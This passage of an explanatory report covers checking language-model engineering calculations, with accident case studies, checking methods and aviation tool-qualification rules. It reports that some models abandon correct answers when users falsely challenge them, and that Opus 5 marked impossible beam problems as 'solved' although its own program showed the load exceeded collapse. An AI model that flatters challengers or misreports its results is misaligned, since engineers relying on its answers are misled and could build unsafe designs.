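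The test didn't include a neutral question about correct work, so some models may simply be too ready to find fault. Either way, an engineer who challenges a correct answer could end up with a wrong one. The leading models almost always defended correct work, so the risk depends heavily on which model the engineer uses.

### How many errors escape?

An escaped error is a wrong answer that passes every check and is used. If a model gives N answers with an error rate of p, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the expected number of escaped errors is

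N × p × (1 − d).

In the hypothetical office with 1,000 calculations a year, an error rate of 2% and reviewers who catch 90% of the errors, two errors escape. If a better model halves the error rate but reviewers now catch only 60% of the errors, the number doubles:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 4.

Automation bias could cause such a fall, because reviewers find errors less often when the model is better. If each check takes 15 minutes, 1,000 checks take 250 hours. In that time, reviewers find 18 errors with the old model, or about one every 14 hours, while equally careful reviewers find nine with the new one, or about one every 28 hours. They may then start to read less closely, or their manager may decide that the checks cost too much.

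The share of errors caught can also fall even when reviewers work as carefully as before. Suppose 16 of the old model's 20 errors are obvious and four are subtle, and reviewers catch all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. They catch 18 of 20, or 90%. If the new model makes ten fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones, the same reviewers catch eight of ten, or 80%, and still miss two. If they also become less careful and miss all four subtle errors, they catch only six of ten.

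In the Georgia Tech exam, 23 of the 30 students (about 77%) found at least one error, which gives a rough idea of d for one subtle answer. Finding one error would be enough if it led them to reject the whole design, but a student who noticed only the wrong limits for Q might have corrected those numbers and kept the design. Reviewers in an engineering office also don't know in advance which answers contain an error.

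## How has a wrong number led to an accident?

Trained people missed wrong numbers long before engineers had language models. Investigators have reconstructed four resulting accidents in enough detail to show why each number seemed acceptable at the time. Nobody died, but a spacecraft and the base of a gas platform were lost, and the people aboard two airliners were endangered.

### The fuel for Air Canada 143

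On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. Its fuel gauges had been blank at departure, so the pilots and technicians calculated the amount of fuel by hand. Judge George Lockwood, who led the official inquiry, reconstructed their calculation in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985).

The technicians measured the depth of fuel in each wing tank with a drip stick, a marked rod that pulls out from under the wing. A table converted the depths to 3,758 and 3,924 litres, or 7,682 in total. The flight plan required at least 22,300 kilograms. To compare the two figures, the crew needed the weight of a litre of fuel, and the fueller gave them 1.77, which is the weight in pounds. Most of Air Canada's aircraft still used pounds, but the new 767 used kilograms, for which the figure is about 0.8.

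| Step | As the crew did it | Correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on board | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 7,682 × 1.77 / 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 "kg" | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to add | 8,703 / 1.77 ≈ 4,900 | 16,120 × 2.2 / 1.77 ≈ 20,000 |

The fueller rounded the crew's figure up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the aircraft needed. The error had grown from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of four because the crew overestimated the fuel already in the tanks and also underestimated the litres needed for the rest.

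The result looked right when they checked it. With 5,000 litres added, the tanks held 12,682 litres, and 12,682 × 1.77 gives 22,447, just above the required 22,300. Captain Pearson checked the figures with his own flight computer and told the others they looked "mathematically correct". The arithmetic was correct, but the units were wrong, and the fuel actually weighed about 10,200 kg.

In Ottawa, technicians measured the tanks again and found 11,430 litres. The fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78, and Pearson calculated just over 20,000, about what he expected after the short first leg. The new measurement could have revealed a leak or a misread drip stick, but not the wrong factor, because Pearson used almost the same one again.

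Comparing the fuel with water would have revealed the error. A litre of water weighs one kilogram and jet fuel is lighter, so a litre of fuel can't weigh 1.77 kg. Air Canada called the factor "specific gravity", which properly means density relative to water, and its flight operations manual gave the value as 0.80. One of the Montreal technicians suspected that the total had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others.

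Air Canada had not trained the pilots or technicians to do this conversion, and had not clearly assigned the job to anyone. That morning in Edmonton, the previous captain and his first officer had checked the aircraft's fuel correctly in about a minute and a half. The captain knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8.

The aircraft should not have left Montreal, because the airline's rules required at least two of the three gauges to work. The gauges had worked on the flight into Montreal, but a technician then blanked them by resetting a circuit breaker for a test, and he forgot to switch it off again when the fueller's arrival distracted him. Pearson had wrongly understood from the previous captain that the aircraft had been flying with blank gauges for more than a day, so he expected to see them blank. Lockwood therefore calls it simplistic to blame the accident on a metric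 mix-up, and he holds Air Canada's management responsible as well as the crews.

Both engines stopped, and Pearson, who was also a glider pilot, landed the aircraft on a disused airfield at Gimli, Manitoba. Air Canada later assigned responsibility for the fuel calculation, revised its drip charts and removed the term "specific gravity" from its fuel form. Lockwood also recommended that fuellers confirm the load independently and that drip sticks be marked in kilograms, so that no conversion would be needed.

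### A wrong digit at Melbourne

On 20 March 2009, the first officer of Emirates flight 407 typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The laptop used the weight to calculate the take-off speeds and engine thrust. Both were too low because the Airbus A340 was 100 tonnes heavier than the weight entered.

When the first officer raised the nose, the aircraft was too slow to fly, and its tail hit the runway. The captain applied full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, striking a light and several antennae. All 275 people on board returned safely to Melbourne.

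In *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes several checks that the error passed.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compare the laptop's weight aloud with the weight in the aircraft's own computer | The pilots left it out, probably because of distractions |
| Compare the speeds and thrust in the aircraft's computer with those on the flight plan | They agreed, because both sets came from the laptop |
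| Read out the weight from the aircraft's computer and from the flight plan | The first officer read 361.9, then 326.9, and "corrected" the second figure to 362.9 |
| Compare a speed that depends mainly on weight, as worked out by each computer | The figures were 265 and 225 knots, and the captain accepted them |

Every check except the second could have found the mistake, because the others compared the laptop's figures with a weight from another source. In the third, the first officer noticed an error but took it for a copying mistake and changed the note on the flight plan. In the last, the two speeds should have been within 2 knots of each other. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5.

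Airline pilots see a wide range of weights and speeds in normal operations, especially if they fly more than one type of aircraft, so the wrong speeds did not look strange. During take-off, the cockpit instruments did not show whether the aircraft was accelerating as fast as it needed to, so the pilots had to judge by feel.

The ATSB and a French research group both reviewed similar events and found at least one serious case a year over about two decades. In the worst, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, killing all seven crew. During the Melbourne investigation, the ATSB warned Australian operators about the risk. Emirates and Airbus also took safety measures. The final report described the lack of any warning of poor acceleration as an industry-wide problem.

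### Thruster firings on the way to Mars

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar array, which made the flywheels spin up, so the spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow them. Each firing slightly changed the spacecraft's path, and the navigators on Earth had to allow for this.

The size of such a push is its impulse, force multiplied by time. The navigators' specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but a program on the ground supplied it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded a push of 4.45 newton-seconds in the file as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. The navigation software therefore treated every push as less than a quarter of its actual size.

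A reader can't tell the unit of a 1 in a data file if it isn't labeled. The pushes were also small and mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. The navigators measured speed from the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows only motion along that line, so they saw little of the error directly.

Format errors kept the team from using the files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the team noticed that the files understated the pushes. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the team relied on email instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved the discrepancy.

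The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point on 23 September. In the last week, the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it fell to as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km, so even the last estimate seemed to leave some margin. After the loss, the navigators recalculated the altitude with corrected data and got 57 km.

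The spacecraft had been calculating the effect of each firing itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake. It found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end. The navigation staff were also running three missions at once. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but it had not prepared one.

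*Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the cost of the orbiter at $125 million. For the next mission, Mars Polar Lander, the failure board recommended checking units throughout the project, auditing the files passed between teams and comparing the main navigation results with those of other methods. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) adds that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran both missions, appointed a new senior manager for the landing and drew up detailed fault trees.

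### A wall that never reached the checking list

On 23 August 1991, a builder was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord when a wall cracked and water rushed in. The base sank within 18 minutes. It consisted of 24 large hollow cells with small triangular spaces between them, and the cracked wall belonged to one of these spaces.

The designers had used a finite-element model, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) summarises the investigation by Statoil, the field's operator. The model had 23,000 pieces, but in the area that failed, it underestimated the shear forces, which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next. Its values were only 53% of the correct ones.

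Engineers could not check every result by hand, so the design software examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for them to check. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains why this wall was not among them. The model underestimated the load, and the Norwegian concrete code's method for calculating strength overestimated what the wall could bear. The code's method predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water. The wall had to withstand 105 metres (70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5), so it appeared to pass, but it failed at about 65 metres.

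A short calculation by hand would have given the right shear force. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), from an association for engineering simulation, points out that it follows exactly from symmetry and the balance of forces. As a simplified example, take a strip of wall one metre high and four metres long under 70 metres of water. The water presses with 70 tonnes on each square metre, or 280 tonnes in all. By symmetry, each end carries half:

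280 / 2 = 140 tonnes.

A model that gave 53% of this would show 74 tonnes. Either figure could look reasonable on a printout, but the hand calculation needs only the water depth and the wall's length, so an error in the model can't affect it.

The wrong shear force was one of several causes. Statoil's team found badly designed reinforcement and a joint that should have had its own detailed analysis. It concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design. Collins and Vecchio were not fully independent, because they studied the failure for the firm responsible for the design. But Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder's investigation reached the same main conclusion and that tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it.

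Statoil's team criticised the project for making few independent checks of the model's results. According to Collins and colleagues, the designers' expensive, formal quality assurance had also missed the errors. Correcting the software would have taken a long time, and each day of delay cost perhaps $1 million in lost gas income. Engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, using pre-computer methods, and most of it was built before the new computer results arrived. According to Industriminne Equinor, a history of the company formerly called Statoil, the replacement had larger safety margins and much more reinforcing steel.

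### Why a second check can add so little

A repeated check can miss an error every time if it reuses the number that is wrong. Suppose that a share s of all errors lies in an input that every reviewer reuses. Each reviewer independently catches a share d of the remaining errors but none of those in the shared input. After k reviewers, the share of errors that escape is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)ᵏ.

Reviewers who all rely on the same input won't catch errors in it. If those make up 30% of all errors and each reviewer catches 90% of the rest, one reviewer misses 37% of all errors, two together miss 30.7%, and a hundred still miss 30%. In Montreal, repeating the multiplication could not reveal the error, however many people did it, because they were using the same wrong conversion factor.

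Engineers can easily make the same mistake with a language model if they check its answer by repeating the arithmetic with the formula and material data it supplied. Asking the model to review its work in the same conversation may be no better, because the wrong value is still in the text.

At Sleipner, the software's results also determined which parts people checked. Something similar happens if an engineer asks a model which parts of its own calculation need checking, because a mistake that makes a part look safe also keeps it off the list of parts to check.

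Time pressure explains less than one might expect. Lockwood considered the fuel calculation too complicated for a busy crew at departure time, but the Edmonton crew managed it in a minute and a half. The ATSB found no time pressure at Melbourne, where the flight was several minutes ahead of schedule. Expectation and distraction contributed more to the error there. Extra time to read a model's answer may therefore help little if the reader already expects it to be right.

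### Where a model differs from a person or a program

Lockwood could question the technician who had thought of halving the total. His testimony helped show that the crew lacked training, a problem an airline can correct. A model asked why it used 1.77 would generate a new explanation, which may not describe what led to the mistake. However, a saved conversation preserves the model's working exactly, whereas the technician in Montreal lost the sheet with his unfinished calculation.

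The Mars software made the same mistake at every thruster firing, so once the engineers knew the factor of 4.45, they could correct all the earlier data and recalculate the path. A model's mistakes are less regular, as the intermittent failures in *EngTrace* showed. An office that finds one wrong answer from a model therefore can't correct the rest by a fixed factor, and may have to recheck every similar calculation.

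Because of this irregularity, asking a model the same question again may expose a wrong answer, whereas the Mars program would have given the same wrong impulse every time.

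## How can an answer be checked before anyone relies on it?

Good checks compare a model's answer with something the model didn't supply, such as a physical limit, a handbook value or another person's calculation.

### Eight checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Mainly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Units | missing or extra factors in a formula, mixed unit systems | wrong signs and wrong plain numbers, such as 3 instead of 6 |
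| Order of magnitude | misplaced decimal points, unit errors of 1,000 or more | any error that leaves the answer a reasonable size |
| Limiting case | conceptual errors, some wrong signs | errors that vanish at the limit, slips in the actual numbers |
| Known case | conceptual errors, wrong signs | slips and bad data in the new case |
| Source of every constant | invented data | a genuine value used in the wrong place |
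| Another method | calculation slips, most conceptual errors | data and assumptions that both methods share |
| Trusted program | calculation slips | wrong inputs, a wrong description of the structure |
| Second qualified person | wrong assumptions, misread questions, impossible problems | anything both people wrongly believe |

For example, suppose a steel arm sticks out 3 metres from a wall and carries a load of 2,000 newtons at a point 2 metres from the wall. An engineer wants to know how far the free end drops. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the formula is

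δ = P a² (3L − a) / (6 E I),

where P is the load, a its distance from the wall, L the length of the arm, E the stiffness of steel (200 gigapascals) and I a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending (here 0.00002 m⁴). The answer is 2.3 mm. A model that wrote 3L + a by mistake would answer 3.7 mm.

The wrong formula passes the first three checks. Its units are right, because adding two lengths gives a length, just as subtracting them does. Its result, a few millimetres, is a reasonable drop for such an arm. The third check is a limiting case, in which the engineer sets one quantity to an extreme where the answer is obvious. With the load right against the wall (a = 0), the end shouldn't drop at all, and both the right and wrong formulas give zero.

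Checking a limiting case would have exposed ChatGPT's mistake about the number of waiting aircraft, though, because its answer stays below one even when the runway is almost always busy.

Testing the formula on a case with a known answer reveals the wrong sign. When the load hangs at the end of the arm (a = L), handbooks give a drop of PL³/(3EI). The correct formula gives the same result, while the wrong one gives twice as much.

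A correct formula with the wrong stiffness would pass all of these checks. If the model used 70 gigapascals, which is about right for aluminium, the answer would be 6.7 mm. To catch this, someone has to look up the stiffness of steel and check that the value applies at the temperature the part will reach.

The engineer can also work out the drop in two parts. The arm bends only between the wall and the load, and the last metre stays straight but tilted. The arm drops by Pa³/(3EI) = 1.33 mm at the load, where its slope is Pa²/(2EI) = 0.001. Over the last metre, that slope adds another 1 mm, so the total is again 2.33 mm. This confirms the formula and the arithmetic, but both methods use the same stiffness, so comparing them can't reveal an error in that value.

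A trusted structural program should give 2.33 mm too. All three calculations assume that the wall holds the arm rigidly. A second engineer who had seen the wall might point out that the mounting bracket can turn slightly. If it turned by 0.002 radians, about a tenth of a degree, the free end would drop another 6 mm, more than twice the calculated amount.

### A second person who calculates first

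Gull and colleagues provide good evidence that a second person can find errors when the procedure requires them to solve the problem themselves. The experts who solved a problem from each template before seeing the solution also received four extra templates per branch with planted errors. These included a wrong exponent in a channel-flow formula, a wrong conversion from kilopascals, and a printed result that was 4% too high.

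Every expert rejected all four planted errors in their branch. Across the first round, 45 of the experts' own answers differed from the template's by more than 1%, and 44 of these differences ended in a rejection.

The experts knew that errors had been planted, so they were probably more careful than they would be in a routine review. Every planted error also changed a number, which the hand calculation was well suited to catch. Whether other flaws were caught depended more on the reviewer. In a later round, one expert rejected a problem because it involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures where they would break down, while the other two experts in that branch approved it.

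### An alarm for two guards

Most of these checks don't help with wrong logic, because a true or false output has no units or size. A truth table works much better.

Suppose a machine has two guards, and an alarm must sound unless both are closed. If G1 and G2 are each true when its guard is closed, the rule is NOT (G1 AND G2). A model simplifying this might write (NOT G1) AND (NOT G2).

| Guard 1 | Guard 2 | NOT (G1 AND G2) | (NOT G1) AND (NOT G2) |
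|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | alarm | alarm |
| open | closed | alarm | silent |
| closed | open | alarm | silent |
| closed | closed | silent | silent |

The wrong version fails in the two of the four rows where just one guard is open. A technician who tested the machine only with both guards closed and then with both open would find that the alarm worked. The correct simplification is (NOT G1) OR (NOT G2), because one open guard is enough to sound the alarm.

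Anyone can read four rows, but ten inputs give 1,024. If a formula is wrong in only one of them, ten different rows picked at random will include it with probability

10 / 1,024 ≈ 1%.

Even a 50% chance of finding it takes 512 tests.

Random testing is more likely to find a mistake when more rows are wrong. With ten guards, an alarm that sounded only when all ten were open would be wrong in 1,022 of the 1,024 rows, and almost any test would reveal the mistake. A formula that is wrong for only one unusual combination of failures is much harder to catch this way, and engineers often build safety logic to handle such combinations.

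A short program can evaluate the original rule and the simplified one for every combination of inputs and list any differences. At a million combinations a second, this takes about a second for 20 inputs, nearly 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60.

### Equivalence checking and proof

For larger formulas, engineers can use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a Boolean formula true. They join the original formula and its simplification with XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true only when its two sides differ. If the solver finds inputs that make the joined formula true, the original and the simplification give different results for those inputs. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the two are equivalent.

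In the alarm example, the joined formula is true when exactly one guard is closed. The solver would return one of these cases, such as guard 1 closed and guard 2 open, and a technician could then try it on the machine.

The solver can rule out many rows at once instead of checking each one. It sets one input, works out what follows, and sets another. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and records the combination that caused it. For instance, if the formula can't be true while guard 1 is open, the solver can discard half the rows. Some formulas still take far too long, but solvers handle many industrial ones with thousands of inputs. Many solvers can also write out a proof that the two formulas never differ. A small separate program can check that proof, so engineers don't have to rely on the solver alone.

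Such a proof covers only the step from one formula to the other. A person who knows the machine still has to compare the original rule with what the machine should do. For a small rule, the truth table is probably the easiest way to do this.

Some numerical answers can also be proved. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) needed the exact load at which a steel beam with two spans collapses, so that they could test models with loads just above and below it. They calculated an upper limit for each beam by finding one way it could collapse. For the lower limit, they found internal forces that balance the load without exceeding the steel's strength anywhere. If the two limits are equal, that figure must be the collapse load. Across 132 beams, the limits differed by at most four parts in a million billion.

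But both calculations used the same reading of the problem. The two spans of each beam have different strengths, and Yang and Wang used the weaker span's strength at the support where the two meet. This is the standard rule, though the original problems didn't state it. Yang and Wang point out that agreement between their methods could not reveal an unstated assumption that both shared.

### When the model uses a program

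A model that writes and runs a Python program avoids most calculation slips, but there are still three places where an error can enter.

- The formula: a program with 3L + a in it will calculate 3.67 mm with perfect arithmetic.
- The inputs: a program with the stiffness of aluminium will return 6.67 mm for a steel arm.
- The reading of the result: a program prints 0.00233 in metres, and the model reports 0.23 mm.

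When Gull and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a Python tool, its accuracy stayed much the same, but the working behind its correct answers contained fewer arithmetic mistakes. The model could choose when to use the tool, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it had to do so every time.

Yang and Wang tested whether being able to run Python helps models notice that a problem is impossible. They asked two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, about beams loaded beyond collapse and disks spinning faster than their burst speed. Part of each question had no valid answer, so the correct response was to decline that part. When the models had Python, they could use standard scientific libraries but not the internet.

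| Model | Impossible beams rejected, without tool | With tool | Impossible disks rejected, without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

All of these differences could be due to chance, but the test included so few problems that it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in Fable 5.1. Neither model rejected any of the solvable problems.

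Opus 5 accepted 28 impossible problems while it had the tool. In 22 of them, its own program had printed a limit below the load or speed in the question. One beam carried 2.273 times its reference load. The program calculated that the beam would collapse at 2.251 times the reference load if the weaker span's strength applied at the middle support, and at 2.307 times if the stronger span's did. Opus 5 used the stronger value, gave a bending moment of −12.91 kilonewton-metres for the unloaded beam, and returned "solved". It added a note that the weaker strength would make that part of the question "unattainable".

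The mistake on this beam is fairly easy to excuse, since the load was only 1% over the limit and the question didn't state the rule about the weaker span. But with the tool, Opus 5 accepted all 20 impossible beams, including those loaded 30% beyond collapse. Better arithmetic could not have helped in most of these cases, because the program had already calculated the correct limit.

An engineer can have the surrounding software, rather than the model, compare the load with the limit and stop if the load is higher. The status the model reports then no longer matters, but someone still has to make sure the software uses the right limit.

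### What simulation specialists advise

Specialists in engineering simulation recommend a similar division of work. For *Catching Your AI's Hallucination*, Wong (2026) interviewed three of them about AI tools that set up simulations or predict their results. Santosh Kini of the software company Keysight proposes a "solver in the loop", in which an established simulation program confirms or spot-checks the AI's predictions. For systems such as aircraft and power plants, he wants people involved at all times.

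Spot checks take less work than full confirmation but often miss rare errors. If one of 100 designs is wrong and the solver checks ten at random, it has a 10% chance of checking the faulty one.

Kini also suggests comparing predictions with standard benchmark problems and looking for results that break physical laws, such as a steady flow in which more fluid goes in than comes out. He would distrust a tool that gives very different results for very similar inputs. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an error, because real structures can change abruptly near a limit, as when a small extra load makes a beam collapse.

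Krystian Link of Rand Simulation, which resells simulation software, told Wong that people who learned on older tools find it easier to notice when an AI result is wrong. Tools that accept plain language mainly open simulation to people without that experience, who may be the least able to check the results. Link would like the software to prompt users for missing information, such as the type of flow, instead of assuming it.

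All three specialists work for companies that sell simulation software, so they have a reason to recommend that customers keep using solvers. Their advice also rests on experience rather than measurements. The central advice is still sensible, because a solver's result doesn't depend on how plausible the AI's prediction looks.

### Can a second model check the first?

A second model would be a much cheaper reviewer than a second engineer. Gull and colleagues tested this kind of review by adding errors to 120 correct solutions. They changed one digit of an intermediate result in 60 solutions and misstated a rule without changing any numbers in the other 60.

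One altered solution is for a problem about water flowing in a channel, which requires the hydraulic radius R. This is the cross-sectional area of the flow (A) divided by the length of the channel's cross-section that the water touches (P). The altered solution gives the formula as R = P/A, but it still divides A (6.48) by P (7.5) and gets the correct 0.864 metres.

Automatic checks of the numbers flagged none of the 60 misstated rules, because every number was right. Four models did only slightly better.

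| Reviewer | Changed digits caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

No reviewer flagged the unaltered versions of these steps, so there were no false alarms. Reviewers could also label a step "other", for nonsense or formatting errors. Counting that label as a catch raises the best result for misstated rules to 33 of 60.

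Using all four reviewers would help if they missed different rules. If their misses were independent, together they would catch about 75%. The real figure is probably lower, because models learn from similar text and are likely to miss some of the same mistakes.

A misstated formula can cause errors later even when the original numbers are right, because engineers reuse formulas. Someone who copied R = P/A into a spreadsheet would get 1.157 metres for this channel. Since the flow depends on R to the power of two-thirds, the spreadsheet would overestimate how much water the channel can carry by more than a fifth.

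Such errors may be rare in practice. Experts who read 300 solutions from five other models found 178 wrong steps in solutions that reached correct answers, and 175 of those steps were calculation slips. The results for changed digits may therefore be more relevant to everyday use, at least on textbook problems.

However, reviewers did much worse on real errors made by models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as a panel, and each accepted 90% to 97% of the wrong steps it judged, excluding those written by an older Llama model. Real errors are often tiny, such as a wrong fourth decimal place, which may explain part of the difference. Replacing the panel with models from other companies barely changed its score, so choosing a reviewer from a different developer may help less than expected.

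A program that only recalculated the written arithmetic did fairly well by comparison. In solutions with correct answers, it found 43% of the wrong steps, and 82% of its flags were real errors. When Gull and colleagues had a model review the steps that the program didn't flag, only seven of the model's 15 flags in these solutions were right.

Models were more helpful in reviewing the problem templates. Three models examined each template's code and three sample problems, and they flagged 24 of the 150 templates. The team found that 34 of the models' 45 criticisms were correct and revised the templates. But of the 147 templates that the models then passed, a majority of the human experts rejected 15.

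The evidence is also better for narrow questions. In the study by Yang and Wang, Opus 5 recognised every impossible design in a new set when asked only whether the load or speed was possible, but accepted about half of them when it had to give a full solution. The researchers also had GPT-6.1-Sol read 94 saved replies and decide whether each one stated that the limit had been exceeded or gave a limit below the load. It agreed with their automatic text search on 83. No person checked either classification, so this agreement does not show that they were right.

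A model reviewer's objection is therefore worth following up, but its approval is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a conceptual error and the reviewer catches a third of them without any false alarms. About 13 of the 993 answers it approves are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 2% to 1.3%.

A model's objections can be wrong too. The models that gave in to students' false claims about correct truss solutions would be poor reviewers, and an engineer who accepted all their objections could replace right answers with wrong ones.

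### When does checking cost more than the calculation?

Suppose a calculation takes h minutes without the model, including any checking that it would need anyway. Asking the model and reading its answer takes q minutes, and checking the answer takes c. A share r of the answers fail the checks, and someone then has to do those calculations without the model. The model saves time only if

q + c + r × h < h.

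For a calculation that takes an hour, with five minutes to ask and 5% of answers failing, the checks must take less than 52 minutes:

5 + c + 0.05 × 60 < 60.

A better model, with 1% of its answers failing, would save only another 2.4 minutes per calculation. Most of the possible time saving comes from keeping the checks short, but shorter checks can easily miss more errors.

An engineer should choose the checks first, according to how much harm a wrong answer could do, and use the model only if doing those checks would still save time. If the only safe enough check is a complete recalculation, the model saves no time. The engineer can instead do the calculation first, then ask the model and investigate any difference. This adds a few minutes and may reveal a mistake in the engineer's own work.

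A model is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An engineer might spend an hour simplifying a formula with ten inputs, while a computer can test a model's simplified version against the original in less than a second. The fuel calculation for Air Canada 143 would have been a poor candidate for a model, because properly checking the answer would have taken a trained crew about as long as doing the calculation.

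If a calculation comes up often, an office can ask the model for a program instead of a single answer and check the program thoroughly once. Gull and colleagues did something similar with their templates. They ran automatic tests on 500 versions of each template and put the templates through up to six rounds of expert review, after which each could generate as many problems as they needed. Reusing a program makes a long check worthwhile, but an error missed in the check will affect every later result, as the wrong units did in the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data.

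## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Aviation has had formal rules for decades on when engineers may check a program once instead of checking each of its results. This check, called tool qualification, formally demonstrates that engineers can trust a tool whose output nobody verifies. The main standards are DO-178C, which covers software on board aircraft, and DO-330, which covers the tools engineers use to write or check that software. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes both, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes equivalent versions. The standards date from 2011, before ChatGPT, but their central principle applies to any tool.

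### Verify the output or qualify the tool

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from an RTCA and EUROCAE user group, has no official force but sets out the rules clearly. A tool needs no qualification in any of these situations:

- The project does not use the tool to show that it has met one of the standard's objectives.
- The tool could put an error into the software, as a code generator could, but someone verifies its output independently of the tool.
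- The tool could only miss an error, as a testing program could, and someone independently verifies its output, including the activity that the tool replaces.

In all other cases, the project has to qualify the tool. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer, could easily introduce errors, but projects don't normally qualify it because they test the software it produces.

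The amount of work needed to qualify a tool depends on how it could fail and how much harm would follow. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level D, where the effect would be minor. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how these levels correspond to tool qualification levels, from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

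| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify skipping other steps | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A level 1 tool must meet 76 objectives, while a level 5 tool must meet only 14. Most tools are at level 5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, and at that level the project needs no evidence of how the maker developed the tool.

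The FAA's circular isn't mandatory. A company may propose another way to comply with the regulations, but a company that chooses to use the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

### Why a general model is hard to qualify

Engineers who use a language model to write code for a level A flight-control computer don't have to qualify the model if they verify the code as thoroughly as they would verify a colleague's. To skip that verification, they must qualify the model at level 1, which would be very difficult.

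The FAA expects a company that changes a qualified tool to analyse the effects of the change. AI models change often, and the developer of an online model can replace it without giving users enough information for such an analysis. An office could run a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers, but it would have to repeat the qualification work to benefit from a better version.

The same question can also produce different answers, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Some systems let the user switch off this randomness, but a small change in the question can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. The intermittent failures in *EngTrace* appeared when only details such as the numbers changed.

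The hardest problem is that a general model has no complete specification. Engineers verify a program by comparing its behaviour with written requirements. For a program that converts pounds to kilograms, one line can define the right output for every input. With a requirement such as "answer engineering questions correctly", testers have no list of permitted questions and cannot tell when the tests are complete. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that the lack of specified behaviour and opaque decision-making together make hazards very difficult to analyse.

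More testing can't fully make up for this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the most critical systems must typically fail less than once in a billion demands. Showing an error rate below 1% required 299 correct answers in a row. By the same reasoning, showing a rate below one in a billion would require about three billion. At one answer a second, that would take 95 years, and the test questions would still have to resemble the ones that engineers ask later. For conventional software, engineers supplement tests with a detailed understanding of how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for current AI.

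They recommend placing simpler components around the AI to check its behaviour, so that the whole system's safety depends little on the AI. This requires clearly defining which outputs are unacceptable.

The same approach may work for tool qualification. If a model only simplifies Boolean formulas, a project can qualify an equivalence checker and leave the model unqualified. The checker could miss an error but couldn't insert one, so it would need qualification at level 4 or 5 instead of level 1. DO-330 includes advice on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

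A project might also ask a model to write the checker. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that when a tool is at qualification levels 1 to 4, the tools used to make it also need qualification unless someone verifies their output. For a checker at those levels, someone would therefore have to verify the model's program or qualify the model.

A project that uses a model only to review calculations would need no evidence about the model's training under level 5, but it would still have to show that the model does its job. In the test with planted errors, the best model reviewer caught only 22 of 60 misstated rules, which would be a poor basis for skipping a human review.

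### NASA's handbook

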